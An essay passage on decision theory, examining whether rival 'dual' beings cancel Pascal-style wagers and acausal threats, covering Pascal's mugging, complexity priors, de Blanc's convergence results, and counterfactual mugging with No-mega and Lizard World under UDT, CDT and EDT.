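According to Duncan, scripture gives the Christian god a slight advantage, but the sceptics' god has a moral advantage. The wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, and a god who rewards people for respecting that fact is less unjust than one who rewards them for ignoring it. Both gods are very improbable, and Duncan thinks that people cannot estimate such tiny probabilities precisely enough to say which is greater. He concludes that the wager favours neither belief nor unbelief.

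This conclusion is a form of the unmanageability version of the symmetry objection, since Duncan does not claim that p and s are equal. But he makes too much of how small they are. If p were one in a billion and s one in a trillion, the gap would be less than a billionth, yet p would be a thousand times as large as s, and a person might be able to see that without estimating either precisely. His stronger point is that the evidence conflicts. A reader who gives scripture much more weight than the moral point, or much less, has no reason to accept the stand-off.

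### What carries over to finite stakes

Someone who argues for building libraries because a distant being might punish refusal has, like Pascal, considered only one possible being. An objector can reply that another being might punish building them.

Any positive probability for the dual would be enough to spoil the comparison if the stake were infinite, but it isn't enough when the stake is finite. Suppose the being has a probability of three in a billion, its dual has a probability of one in a billion, and the punishment is a loss of ten billion units. If both beings predict perfectly, the expected loss is 30 units for refusing to build and 10 for building. The dual weakens the case for building libraries but leaves an advantage of 20 units.

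Many of the reasons for ranking gods are missing here. No scripture or tradition supports belief in the distant being, and we need not assume that it is morally perfect. In the closest case from the debate about Pascal, which Duncan discusses briefly, imperfect gods or demons favour Christians or sceptics. Scripture and morality then support neither side, and he concludes that there is no reason to think either kind of god more likely.

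Having no reason to think one possibility more likely than another doesn't show that they are equally likely. Pascal seems to have inferred otherwise when he gave God's existence a probability of one half because reason could not settle the question. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result "a monstrous premiss". A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that doesn't give it an even chance of winning. The objector can fairly demand that the library builder consider other beings, but needs a separate argument to show that those beings leave the two choices equally good.

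## Must the punisher and the rewarder be equally probable?

An objector with no evidence about the library-loving being or its dual may appeal to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give possibilities equal probabilities when one has no reason to favour any of them. The rule works well for dice, but people already know that a die is close to a perfect cube and that each face comes up about a sixth of the time in long runs of throws. Nobody knows anything comparable about beings in other universes.

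A probability of one half can come from ignorance or from evidence that two outcomes are equally likely, and new evidence can change it more easily in the first case. Suppose a laboratory has tossed one coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. Another coin comes from a joke shop that sells biased coins, and the buyer has no idea which way it leans. She gives each coin a one-half chance of landing heads, and then each lands heads ten times in a row. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, her probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 0.5005 for the tested coin and to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the other. An even split between a punisher and a rewarder is like the one for the joke-shop coin, because the first bit of evidence would shift it.

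The principle also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If a distant being either favours building libraries or opposes it, indifference gives each side a probability of one half. But if we sort the beings by motive, into those that want libraries, those that want the land left empty, and those that want the timber for ships, indifference gives a probability of one third to a being that favours building and two thirds to one that opposes it. The two sides are no longer equally probable, even though we have learned nothing new about the beings.

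The dual-agent argument has a better basis than this, because its proposer also appealed to a complexity prior. With that prior, the claim that an agent and its dual are about equally probable is precise enough to check.

### How far apart two duals can be

Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates how severe a complexity prior is in *Pascal's Muggle*. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits (binary digits) to specify gets a prior probability of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. To make it as likely as not, a person needs evidence that is about a million times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Ordinary observation can provide evidence this strong. Anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results comes to believe in a sequence that had a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

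Suppose the shortest description of an agent A is K(A) bits long. We can describe its dual A* by adding the instruction "swap the two responses" to the description of A. The instruction is c bits long for every agent, so K(A*) is at most K(A) + c. Swapping the responses again turns A* back into A, so K(A) is also at most K(A*) + c. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c bits, and the probabilities differ by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. If the instruction takes 10 bits, neither agent can be more than 1,024 times as probable as the other.

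This guarantees only rough equality. Suppose A takes 100 bits to describe, its dual takes 110, and the stake is 2¹²⁰ units:

| | Probability | Stake | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2¹²⁰ | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| A* | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 2¹²⁰ | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

The two contributions point in opposite directions, so by the formula for a pair, A's side wins by 1,047,552 units. The dual cancels less than a tenth of one percent of A's contribution. Even a difference of one bit would leave half of it. Since descriptions come in whole bits, two lengths that are not exactly equal must differ by at least that much. (Some versions of the prior add up the probability of every description instead of using only the shortest, and these allow smaller gaps.)

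Describing a mind would take far more than a hundred bits, but the result does not depend on the exact length. If A took a million bits and A* took a million and ten, a stake of 2 to the power 1,000,020 would leave the same 1,047,552 units.

An objector could restore exact equality by choosing a different language for the descriptions. Suppose every description had to begin with an extra bit, where 0 means "as described" and 1 means "with the responses swapped". An agent and its dual would then have shortest descriptions of the same length. But this builds the principle of indifference into the language. It makes a being that wants libraries and punishes people for building them as probable as one that wants libraries and punishes people for refusing to build them, and nothing we know about minds gives us a reason to choose a language with that result.

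The choice of language is a problem for the other side too, because A may have the shorter description in one language and A* in another. Even after settling on a language, an agent may be unable to tell which is simpler, since no general method can find the shortest description of everything. The bound on duals therefore undermines the cancellation version of the objection but gives some support to the unmanageability version.

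### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the classic statement of how much a tiny imbalance can matter. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, one arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The number in the threat has four arrows and is far larger still.

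A short computer program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3, so mentioning it adds very little to the length of a hypothesis. The complexity prior does penalise the stranger's powers, because a full description of them would have to include the laws of another universe and much about the stranger's mind. But this penalty is far too small to offset the number of lives. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this probability hardly reduces it.

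Yudkowsky accepts that rival gods defeat Pascal's original wager, with its infinite utilities, but he thinks finite stakes are different. If the probabilities of the scenarios did not exactly balance, an agent that calculated them would be "overwhelmingly dominated by whatever tiny differentials existed". An agent that refused to pay because of a minute chance that paying would kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people would have the same problem as one that paid.

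Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue. The mugger, who assures Pascal that his powers are finite, offers him a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness, and Pascal hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky later complained that this is too few days to show the problem, because he would put the chance of a random person having such powers below one in 10¹⁸.

Even a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives may not be enough to make an improbable threat matter. A googol is roughly 2³³², so a hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits to describe is improbable enough to offset it. Offsetting a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) would take a description of more than a googol bits, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Stakes can outgrow improbability when they grow by repeated exponentiation while the probability falls by a single exponentiation. An acausal threat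 with smaller stakes, such as the population of a galaxy, may therefore be negligible with or without a dual.

### An act nobody has mentioned and a threat somebody has made

The symmetry objection came up almost at once in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. A reader asked why refusing the five dollars should make the deaths more likely instead of less. Typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could also cause immense suffering if this world is an oddly programmed simulation. People type them without worrying because typing them could just as easily save lives.

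Another reader answered that the stranger had said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third compared the stranger's threat with typing QWERTYUIOP. No evidence connects typing QWERTYUIOP with saving or destroying anybody, so the probabilities stay at their prior values, which are the same for both outcomes as far as anyone knows. The threat, this reader argued, is at least slight evidence, which is enough when so many lives are at stake.

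Suppose refusing and paying each have a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ of leading to the deaths, and the stake is 10³⁰ units. Before the stranger speaks, each choice has an expected loss of 10¹⁰ units, so the two cancel. Suppose his words are one percent more likely if he would kill on refusal than if he would kill on payment. The expected loss from refusing is then about one percent larger than the expected loss from paying, a difference of about 100 million units.

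The evidence may be weaker than this. Some readers pointed out that a being with powers from outside the universe might not behave as people do, and that anyone who can gain by lying is a poor witness. A user in another LessWrong discussion added that someone known to give in to such threats will attract people who make them, whether or not those people have any powers. These are good reasons for distrust, but for the possibilities to cancel, they would have to make the threat exactly as likely on either hypothesis. Yudkowsky argues that even if the priors had balanced perfectly, it would be very strange for the two likelihoods to match to as many decimal places as stakes of 3↑↑↑3 lives would require.

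A user in that discussion also defended symmetry by appealing to the length of hypotheses. The user argued that a hypothesis connecting some act with a vast payoff has to be long, and that anyone who considers hypotheses of that length must also consider others of similar probability in which the same act has the opposite payoff. On this view, without evidence to separate these hypotheses, the stranger's claim adds no significant expected value either way.

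The reply was that nobody reasons like this about an ordinary mugger with a gun. He might shoot only people who pay, or reward those who refuse, but what he says and what we know of muggers make it much more likely that he will shoot people who refuse. If he claims to have a ray gun or a black hole generator instead, his threat is less credible, but refusing still looks more dangerous than paying. It is hard to see why an even more powerful weapon would change that. The person who made this reply accepted the symmetry argument for cases with no mugger, such as clapping one's hands on the off chance of saving a vast number of lives.

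The argument from length has two further weaknesses. Hypotheses with vast stakes need not be especially long, since 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description. And the swap instruction guarantees only that opposite hypotheses have similar lengths, and therefore similar probabilities. Yudkowsky doubted that the probabilities were equal even for QWERTYUIOP. He wrote that saving the world by typing those letters and destroying it by typing them are different scenarios, and that an agent that actually calculated their probabilities, without wanting them to cancel, might well get different numbers.

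A fully acausal threat is closer to QWERTYUIOP than to the mugger, because the being sends no message. One reader suggested that even the thought of QWERTYUIOP could be evidence, since whoever runs the simulation might have put it into the person's head. A being with no causal contact with its target can't do that. If a person thinks of a being that punishes refusal before she thinks of its dual, the order may reflect something about her own imagination, but it is not a message from either being. Any reason to favour one of the pair has to come from the prior or from what she knows about which kinds of beings are likely to exist.

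### Sums that never settle

The dual-agent argument also assumes that the sum over all pairs is well defined. With infinitely many pairs, it may not be.

Suppose that the first rewarder of an act adds 1 unit to the case for it, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, and that each is matched by a punisher that subtracts the same amount. If we add them pair by pair, the total is 0. If we add two rewarders for every punisher, still counting every being eventually, the total approaches 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and if we add two punishers for every rewarder, it approaches −0.69. If the contributions grow instead, as in 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + 4 − 4 and so on, adding them in pairs again gives 0, but adding the same numbers in the order 1 + 2 − 1 + 4 − 2 + 8 − 4 and so on gives a total that grows without limit.

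The beings have no order of their own, and the order in which someone lists them can't be a reason to build libraries. Pairing each being with its dual is one natural way to add them up, but it is just as natural to go from the simplest beings to the most complex, which puts duals with longer descriptions later in the list. If the total depends on this choice, we can say only that the possibilities cancel when added in pairs, which is much weaker than saying that they cancel.

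The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that an agent with a prior of this general kind faces an even worse problem. In his setting, the agent chooses an input, an unknown environment returns a number, and the agent's utility depends on that number. The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, and these probabilities must stay above some positive computable function, so that they don't shrink too fast. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untested input fails to converge.

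The proof uses a sequence B that grows too fast for any computable function to stay above it permanently. If all programs are listed in order, B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs produces on a given input. If a computable function f did stay above B, some program could compute its own position n in the list, calculate f(n), and output a larger number, which would make B(n) larger than f(n) after all.

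De Blanc then turns the program that produces B(j) into a hypothesis about the environment under which the utility at stake is at least B(j). A computable function limits how quickly the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink, and B overtakes it again and again. So for infinitely many hypotheses, the probability times the size of the utility is at least 1. The terms of a convergent sum must shrink towards zero, and these do not, so their sum does not converge in any order.

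De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. This is closer to UDT, because it evaluates whole policies. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, as when both promises and threats can grow without bound, the expected utility is undefined. (The limits must be ones that a program can find its way past, which is true of any computable utility function without limits.)

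The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, so it doesn't directly cover the target of a fully acausal threat, which cares about things it will never perceive. De Blanc notes that for such an agent, convergence would depend on the particular utility function, and that the argument might extend to more utility functions. It seems likely to extend to someone whose concern for distant people grows without limit with their number, since we can imagine a being that harms B(j) of them.

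When the sum has no value, the possibilities do not cancel, just as infinite rewards and punishments did not. But the threatener gains nothing either, since complying has no higher expected utility than refusing. The problem also arises in causal reasoning. De Blanc's agent interacts with its environment causally, so a CDT agent with the same prior and an unbounded utility function has the same problem.

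In the discussion of *Alternate approaches to Pascal's mugging*, a participant wondered whether non-convergence and the mugging were the same problem. The mugging can arise without non-convergence. An agent that considers only a thousand hypotheses always gets a finite total, but one of those hypotheses may involve a mugger whose vast stake outweighs everything else.

### Three remedies and what they cost

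De Blanc thinks the simplest way out may be *bounded utility*, a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. Expected utilities then always converge, and the order of the terms no longer matters. A bound also deals with many muggings. In an example from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that a mugger will keep his word. The mugger asks for $20 and promises $100 quadrillion, so the offer's expected value is $100. If the agent can't value anything at more than $20 billion, the promise's expected value is at most $0.00002.

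The drawback of bounded utility is that an agent near its limit has almost nothing left to care about. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* describes an immortal agent that enjoys itself for a million years, reaches the limit and starves to death because every further act is equally worthless. Raising the limit postpones this but leaves the agent open to larger muggings. Bounded utility also doesn't guarantee a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that an idealised agent that considers all computable environments also needs a continuous utility function, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Otherwise, the agent may always do better by putting off some worthwhile act for one more step. For example, if acting on day n is worth 1 − 1/n and never acting is worth nothing, no day is best.

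The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. In a world with 3↑↑↑↑3 people, hardly any of them can have sole control over what happens to all the rest, so a person should think it very unlikely that she does. This *leverage penalty* reduces the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it would let her affect. According to *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people would be roughly one in 10ⁿ. A mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number.

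The leverage penalty alone doesn't make the sum converge. A 1/N chance of saving N lives is worth one life, and adding up one life for every possible N gives an infinite total. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. In 2013 he saw no better prior, though he called the proposal recent and weak.

Yudkowsky also describes a drawback of this prior. Suppose the mugger opens a fiery hole in the sky to prove his powers. Someone who gives him one chance in a googolplex of saving a googolplex lives still can't believe him, because no experience in a human lifetime could provide enough evidence to overcome those odds. She would also have to reject a simple and well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity could one day support a googolplex people. Her behaviour can still be more sensible than her beliefs. If the hole in the sky makes the mugger's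 claim a billion times more probable, paying him is worth about a billion lives in expectation, so she hands over the five dollars while still practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever and would prefer to conclude that his prior had been wrong.

It is less clear that the leverage penalty applies to acausal threats. Hanson's argument is based on how many people can be solely responsible for an outcome. But an EDT or UDT agent may treat its choice as correlated with those of a huge number of near-copies. If a distant being responds to what they all do, each of them can regard the outcome as depending on its own decision, and this position need not be rare.

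The remaining remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nearly everyone does this in daily life, and it would rule out most imagined punishers along with their duals. But the result then depends on how one describes the risk, as the EA Forum entry points out. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives an example with a 20-sided die. A man ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. A friend offers to pay him a penny each time the die shows 1 to 19, in return for everything he owns if it shows 20. If he considers one roll at a time, he accepts every time, since by his rule he can't lose, although after 14 rolls he has probably lost everything. If he considers the 14 rolls together, the chance of ruin is 51%, and he refuses. The same problem arises for a smaller threshold if the die has more sides.

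The same thing happens with possible punishers. Suppose a person ignores any probability below one in a million, and can imagine a million beings that would punish her for refusing to build libraries, each with a probability of one in a billion. Each falls below her threshold, but if they exist independently, the chance that at least one of them exists is about one in a thousand. She has to decide how to group them before she can apply her rule, just as someone applying the principle of indifference has to decide whether to sort the beings by side or by motive.

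## Does the objection change what updateless decision theory recommends?

A UDT agent is more exposed than other agents to threats and promises from imagined beings. It chooses its policy using its prior, so it also gives weight to beings that its evidence has since ruled out. This exposure causes the most trouble in counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that defenders of UDT often use to recommend it.

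### Why a UDT agent is supposed to pay

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the *Counterfactual Mugging* puzzle in a LessWrong post of the same name in March 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks a person for $100, and on heads it gives the person $10,000 if they would have paid on tails. A UDT agent pays because the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

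Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The person had no warning, so she could not have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused. She will never see Omega again, so she can't be protecting her reputation. She also can't justify paying by pointing to other branches of a quantum multiverse in which the coin landed heads, because Nesov stipulates that it lands the same way in nearly all of them.

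One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Suppose Omega apologises to her because it would have given her $10,000 but predicted that she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Before the coin lands, both meetings are equally likely, so she should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing to pay beforehand, according to LessWrong, but they refuse once the coin has landed.

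*Towards a New Decision Theory* models the puzzle as a short computer program that runs once for each side of the coin, and the agent gives the answer with the better average result over the two runs. The program contains only Omega and a fair coin. *Another attempt to explain UDT* states explicitly that, "by assumption", the decision affects both outcomes and the two have equal weight.

### The calculation with No-mega

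No-mega first appeared in the comments on Nesov's post. It is as trustworthy as Omega but never asks for anything. It predicts whether a person would have paid Omega, and gives $10,000 to those who would have refused. No-mega can make the same apology to people who pay, telling them that it would have given them $10,000 if they had been the sort of person who refuses.

In November 2020 a LessWrong user put No-mega into a UDT agent's prior and concluded that the agent should refuse Omega. The user gave Omega and No-mega a probability of one half each:

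| Possibility | Probability | If the agent would pay Omega | If it would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

When Omega appears and reports tails, the agent learns that it is in neither No-mega's world nor the heads world. Yet it still takes the heads world into account. If it ignored No-mega's world because it knows it isn't there, it would have to ignore the heads world for the same reason, and would then have no reason to pay.

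More generally, let a be the probability of Omega and b the probability of No-mega. Paying is worth 4,950a and refusing is worth 10,000b, so paying is better only if a/b is greater than 10,000/4,950, or about 2.02. The ratio is close to two because No-mega always pays refusers, whereas Omega pays only on heads. The extra 0.02 comes from the $100 the agent loses on tails. (A commenter on Nesov's post had already worked out a threshold, and found that paying is better if No-mega's share of the probability is below 9/29. That calculation treated $10,000 as only ten times as much as $100. With the correct amounts the threshold is 99/299, or about 0.33.)

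The figure of 2.02 also depends on No-mega's prize, which we can set at any amount. If the prize is R dollars, Omega must be more than R/4,950 times as probable as No-mega. That is about 10 times for a prize of $50,000 and about 202 times for $1 million.

### Does the argument prove too much?

One reader of the 2020 argument replied that No-mega can overturn any thought experiment. Another being might pay $50,000 to people who do pay Omega, or reward people for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, or for cooperating in one. The same reply applies to Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a policy of taking one box is worth $979,000 more than a policy of taking both. But another being might give $1 million to anyone who would take both boxes if they met the predictor. If exactly one of the two exists, the policy of taking one box is better only when the predictor is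 more than 1.02 times as probable as this being.

The reader concluded that we should exclude No-mega from the puzzle. A participant in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, another LessWrong discussion, agrees. On this view, thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, and if outside beings interfere with the test, we should redesign it. Similarly, nobody objects to CDT because a falling refrigerator might crush Newcomb's boxes.

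This is a good defence of the puzzle. UDT recommends paying if the description includes Omega and excludes No-mega, and refusing if it includes a sufficiently probable No-mega. The two recommendations are consistent. But an argument proves too much only if it leads to something false, and it may be true that what a UDT agent does in almost any situation depends on what else is in its prior. Unlike the agent in the puzzle, a real agent doesn't get its prior from the puzzle's description.

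The user who had raised the objection saw a difference between the puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, the user argued, one should ignore a stray god, because worrying about it is like accepting Pascal's wager. But planning to pay Omega before meeting it is also a bet on an imagined god, so one should ignore Omega too and not plan to pay. The reader replied that this treats refusal as a default, and expected utility has no defaults. That seems right, because ignoring both Omega and No-mega leaves paying and refusing tied before the meeting, with no reason to prefer refusing.

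### Do the unspecified No-megas cancel?

The same reader thought that excluding No-mega might be unnecessary. If we allow every kind of No-mega, their incentives point in all directions and almost certainly cancel, which is what the dual-agent argument tried to prove. The most important of these beings is No-mega's opposite, which gives $10,000 to people who *would* pay Omega. If its probability is c, paying is better when 4,950a is greater than 10,000(b − c). If b and c are equal, any positive probability of Omega justifies paying.

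But a small gap between b and c can reverse the result. Suppose Omega and No-mega are equally probable, and No-mega's opposite is half as probable because its shortest description is one bit longer. Refusing then gains 5,000b from No-mega, net of its opposite, while paying gains 4,950a from Omega, so refusing narrowly wins. The bound on how far two duals can differ allows gaps much larger than one bit.

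The gap can also be small in absolute terms. If Omega has a probability of one in a billion, refusing is better if No-mega is more probable by just half a billionth. A commenter on the 2020 argument said more generally that the less probable a decision problem was initially, the more likely something else in the prior outweighs it.

The gap may equally well favour paying. The 2020 argument includes No-mega in the prior but leaves out its opposite, so it gives no good reason to think that a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega. This reply doesn't prove that the agent pays, however.

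### Is No-mega harder to describe than Omega?

A complexity prior may make Omega more probable than No-mega. No-mega's rule refers to Omega, so a full description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer as well as No-mega's response to it. A defender of paying suggested that this might take 100 extra bits, which would make No-mega about 10³⁰ times less probable than Omega. The agent should pay if Omega is more than 2.02 times as probable as No-mega, which corresponds to a difference of just over one bit. Paying would therefore still be right if the difference were only 2 bits.

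The person who made the 2020 argument objected that No-mega wouldn't need to simulate a meeting with Omega, because one can often predict what a program will do without running it. That doesn't matter here, because No-mega's rule still has to specify what it is predicting, however it makes the prediction.

A larger prize is a more serious difficulty, because writing 10³⁴ instead of 10,000 takes very few extra bits. If No-mega offers 10³⁴ dollars, it is worth more to a refuser than Omega is to a payer, even with a 100-bit penalty, provided the agent values every dollar equally. No-mega's opposite can offer just as much, so the result again depends on the difference between their probabilities.

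A being can also reward refusal without referring to Omega. For example, it might reward people who never give money to strangers. This rule is short, and anyone who pays Omega breaks it. The argument from description length therefore works against the original No-mega, with its modest prize, but not against every being that would reward refusal.

### What changes when Omega appears?

Perhaps the agent can ignore No-mega once it has met Omega. UDT allows something like this in ordinary cases. In an example from the 2020 discussion, an agent gives a 75% probability to seeing a sign that offers $5 for pressing a red button, and 25% to seeing a sign that offers $5 for pressing a green one. When it sees the green-button sign, it presses the green button. It still gives the red-button sign a weight of 75%, but its response to the green-button sign makes no difference in worlds where it sees the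 red-button sign.

Wei Dai had built this idea into *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent can ignore any possible world in which it never receives its present input, without setting that world's probability to zero, as long as what happens there doesn't depend on its answer. In one of his examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The policy with the best average score gives the same predictions as ordinary updating, so after two red balls and one white ball have been removed, the agent gives the next ball a 3/7 chance of being red.

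The same reasoning lets the agent ignore most imagined beings when Omega asks for money. If a being rewards people for wearing hats on Tuesdays, the agent's answer to Omega doesn't affect the reward. But No-mega's payment does depend on the agent's answer to Omega. Although the agent never meets Omega in No-mega's world, No-mega works out what the agent would have said. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* admits to having overlooked this by assuming that an answer to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists. A defender of UDT can hardly insist that an answer matters only where somebody asks for it, because the reason for paying Omega is that the answer matters on heads, where Omega never asks for the $100.

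The meeting might still seem to be evidence that Omega is more common than No-mega. The person who started *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* answers with a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, why doesn't it update on the coin as well? If it doesn't update on either, only its original prior matters. With Omega and No-mega equally probable beforehand, the recommendation depends on what the agent takes into account:

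| What the agent takes into account | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the meeting nor the coin | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| The meeting but not the coin | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Both | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The usual argument for paying uses the middle row. An agent that updates on everything refuses to pay, and so does one that updates on nothing. A participant in the 2020 discussion defended the middle row by arguing that setting aside the coin's result while keeping the knowledge of Omega gives a problem one can solve, but admitted that UDT aims to set aside all observations, not just the convenient ones.

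Another participant in the older discussion gave a better answer. With a broad prior, the reason to pay is that beings like Omega are more probable than beings like No-mega to begin with. This answer doesn't rely on an update, but it needs an argument about the prior, such as the one from description length.

### Choosing before any being appears

The critic in the 2010 discussion, which also produced the dual-agent argument, applied this to a real person. Omega and No-mega both judge her by the disposition she has before meeting either of them. If she is disposed to pay Omega, she loses when No-mega comes, and if she is disposed to refuse, she loses when Omega comes. She doesn't know which is more common, so she can only guess. The critic thought that choosing correctly would require more accurate probabilities than any human could supply, and reported that Nesov himself had admitted he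 didn't know what he would do in real life.

Nesov answered that she doesn't have to decide in advance. People commit early to convince others who can't follow their reasoning. Omega and No-mega can follow any reasoning, so she can wait until somebody asks and work out the answer then.

That removes the problem of timing, but she still lacks the information she needs. A UDT agent that waits must use the same prior it had at the start. Waiting may still help, because UDT allows the agent to learn the results of its own calculations. For example, it might work out that No-mega has a longer description than Omega. But it cannot treat Omega's arrival as a reason to give Omega more weight.

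Nesov also said that the puzzle's description fixes what exists, so a person isn't meant to reach the puzzle by observing the world. The critic asked what would happen if Omega turned up and proved that no rival existed. Nesov replied that Omega would have to show that the rival was missing from practically all the possible worlds the agent cares about, not just the one they were in. The critic called this a very tall order. Nesov's answer is consistent, but it implies that no ordinary meeting with Omega could put a person in the situation the puzzle describes, which is largely the critic's point about real life.

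### Lizard World

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), published on LessWrong as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, develops the problem further. It imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where the lizards richly reward agents that act on everything they have observed. A UDT agent on Earth will therefore refuse Omega if the lizards' reward is large enough. If Omega is certain to appear on Earth, the reward must be worth more than $4,950.

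Lizard World needn't be nearly that probable. If its probability is one in a million, a reward of $5 billion is enough. An agent that updates would dismiss Lizard World after a few years on Earth, but a UDT agent would not, because nothing it sees on Earth lowers Lizard World's prior weight.

Demski argues that people who say UDT solves counterfactual mugging assume the agent has somehow come to know which problem it faces. To learn this from experience, an agent must start with a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds. But a UDT agent with such a prior may keep responding to incentives from those worlds, no matter how much it observes of its own world.

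A reader replied that worlds that reward an act affect the agent's behaviour only if they outweigh the "Anti-Lizard-Worlds" that penalise it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel. He now expected that, unless someone designed the prior to avoid it, other possible worlds would influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world in many situations.

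He also noted that the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds at once, so their description would not have to single out Earth. If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, rewarding behaviour in many worlds may leave only a small reward for what the agent does on Earth. The lizards could avoid this problem by rewarding only agents that refuse such offers in every world.

### Do CDT and EDT agents escape?

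CDT and EDT agents use the probabilities they have after observing their situation. Once Omega has appeared and reported tails, neither kind of agent cares what would have happened on heads. If they are also sure that No-mega doesn't exist in their world, they have no reason to consider No-mega further.

An EDT agent still has to consider distant beings whose behaviour is correlated with its own, if they may exist in its own world or in other universes that its evidence doesn't rule out. A CDT agent normally considers only beings that its act can causally affect. CDT agents therefore have the fewest imagined punishers and rewarders to consider, and UDT agents have the most.

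But a CDT agent faces a version of this problem too. A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagined a god who never intervenes in the world, but rewards people after death if they have not eaten apples. Avoiding apples would *cause* the reward, so a CDT agent has to count it. If this god has a probability of one in a billion and the reward is worth a trillion units, never eating an apple gains the agent 1,000 units in expectation. This is Pascal's wager with a finite reward. Another god may reward people who do eat apples, so the agent has to compare the two gods, just as a UDT agent has to compare No-mega with its opposite.

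Demski agreed that this problem affects everyone, but thought that UDT agents were much worse off. Agents that update can use evidence to reduce the probability of such gods, and their designers can correct their estimates of what is valuable. A simplicity prior may also help them. He didn't think any of this solves the problem of Lizard World.

Evidence helps only if the rival possibilities predict different observations. The god who rewards apple-avoiders and the god who rewards apple-eaters both leave no trace until after death, so everything a person sees in life is equally likely whichever of them exists. If the first god starts out three times as probable as the second, he is still three times as probable after eighty years. With gods like these, a CDT agent depends on its prior as much as a UDT agent does. UDT agents are worse off where evidence could have shown which possibility was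 true, as it could with lizards.

No-mega itself can also be a problem for a CDT agent. Suppose that before any coin toss, somebody offers the agent the contract Nesov mentions, with a $1,000 fine for refusing Omega. If Omega and No-mega make their predictions after the agent signs, signing can affect what both of them do. The agent then faces the same expected values as in the first table, so it sees value in signing only if it thinks Omega is more than about twice as probable as No-mega.

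### Is this a refutation of UDT?

UDT is a rule for choosing a policy given a prior. The No-mega argument changes the prior, and the recommended policy changes with it, as it should. To refute UDT, a critic would need to find a reasonable prior for which UDT recommends a plainly bad policy.

Lizard World may be such a case. Demski imagines a defender of UDT who says that the agent gives up something on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. In his other example, Omega returns every week, says that it is still using the result of the first coin toss, and asks for another $100. After two years, a UDT agent has paid $10,400 because the first toss landed tails, and it will keep paying as long as Omega keeps asking. People disagree about whether this is foolish. One reader was happy to pay every time, since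 $10,000 a week on heads would have been an excellent deal.

Demski considers a modified rule under which the agent updates on each fact, but only after a delay. It could pay Omega for a while and then stop, and it would eventually stop letting the lizards affect what it does on Earth. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule. Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* point out that an agent can't learn from everything and also keep all the benefits of not updating, and that no general rule identifies in advance which updates are safe. One concludes that the choice of prior is in an important sense arbitrary. Another proposal lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility or reflects further on how to set priors. That would at least allow someone who had never thought of No-mega to take it into account.

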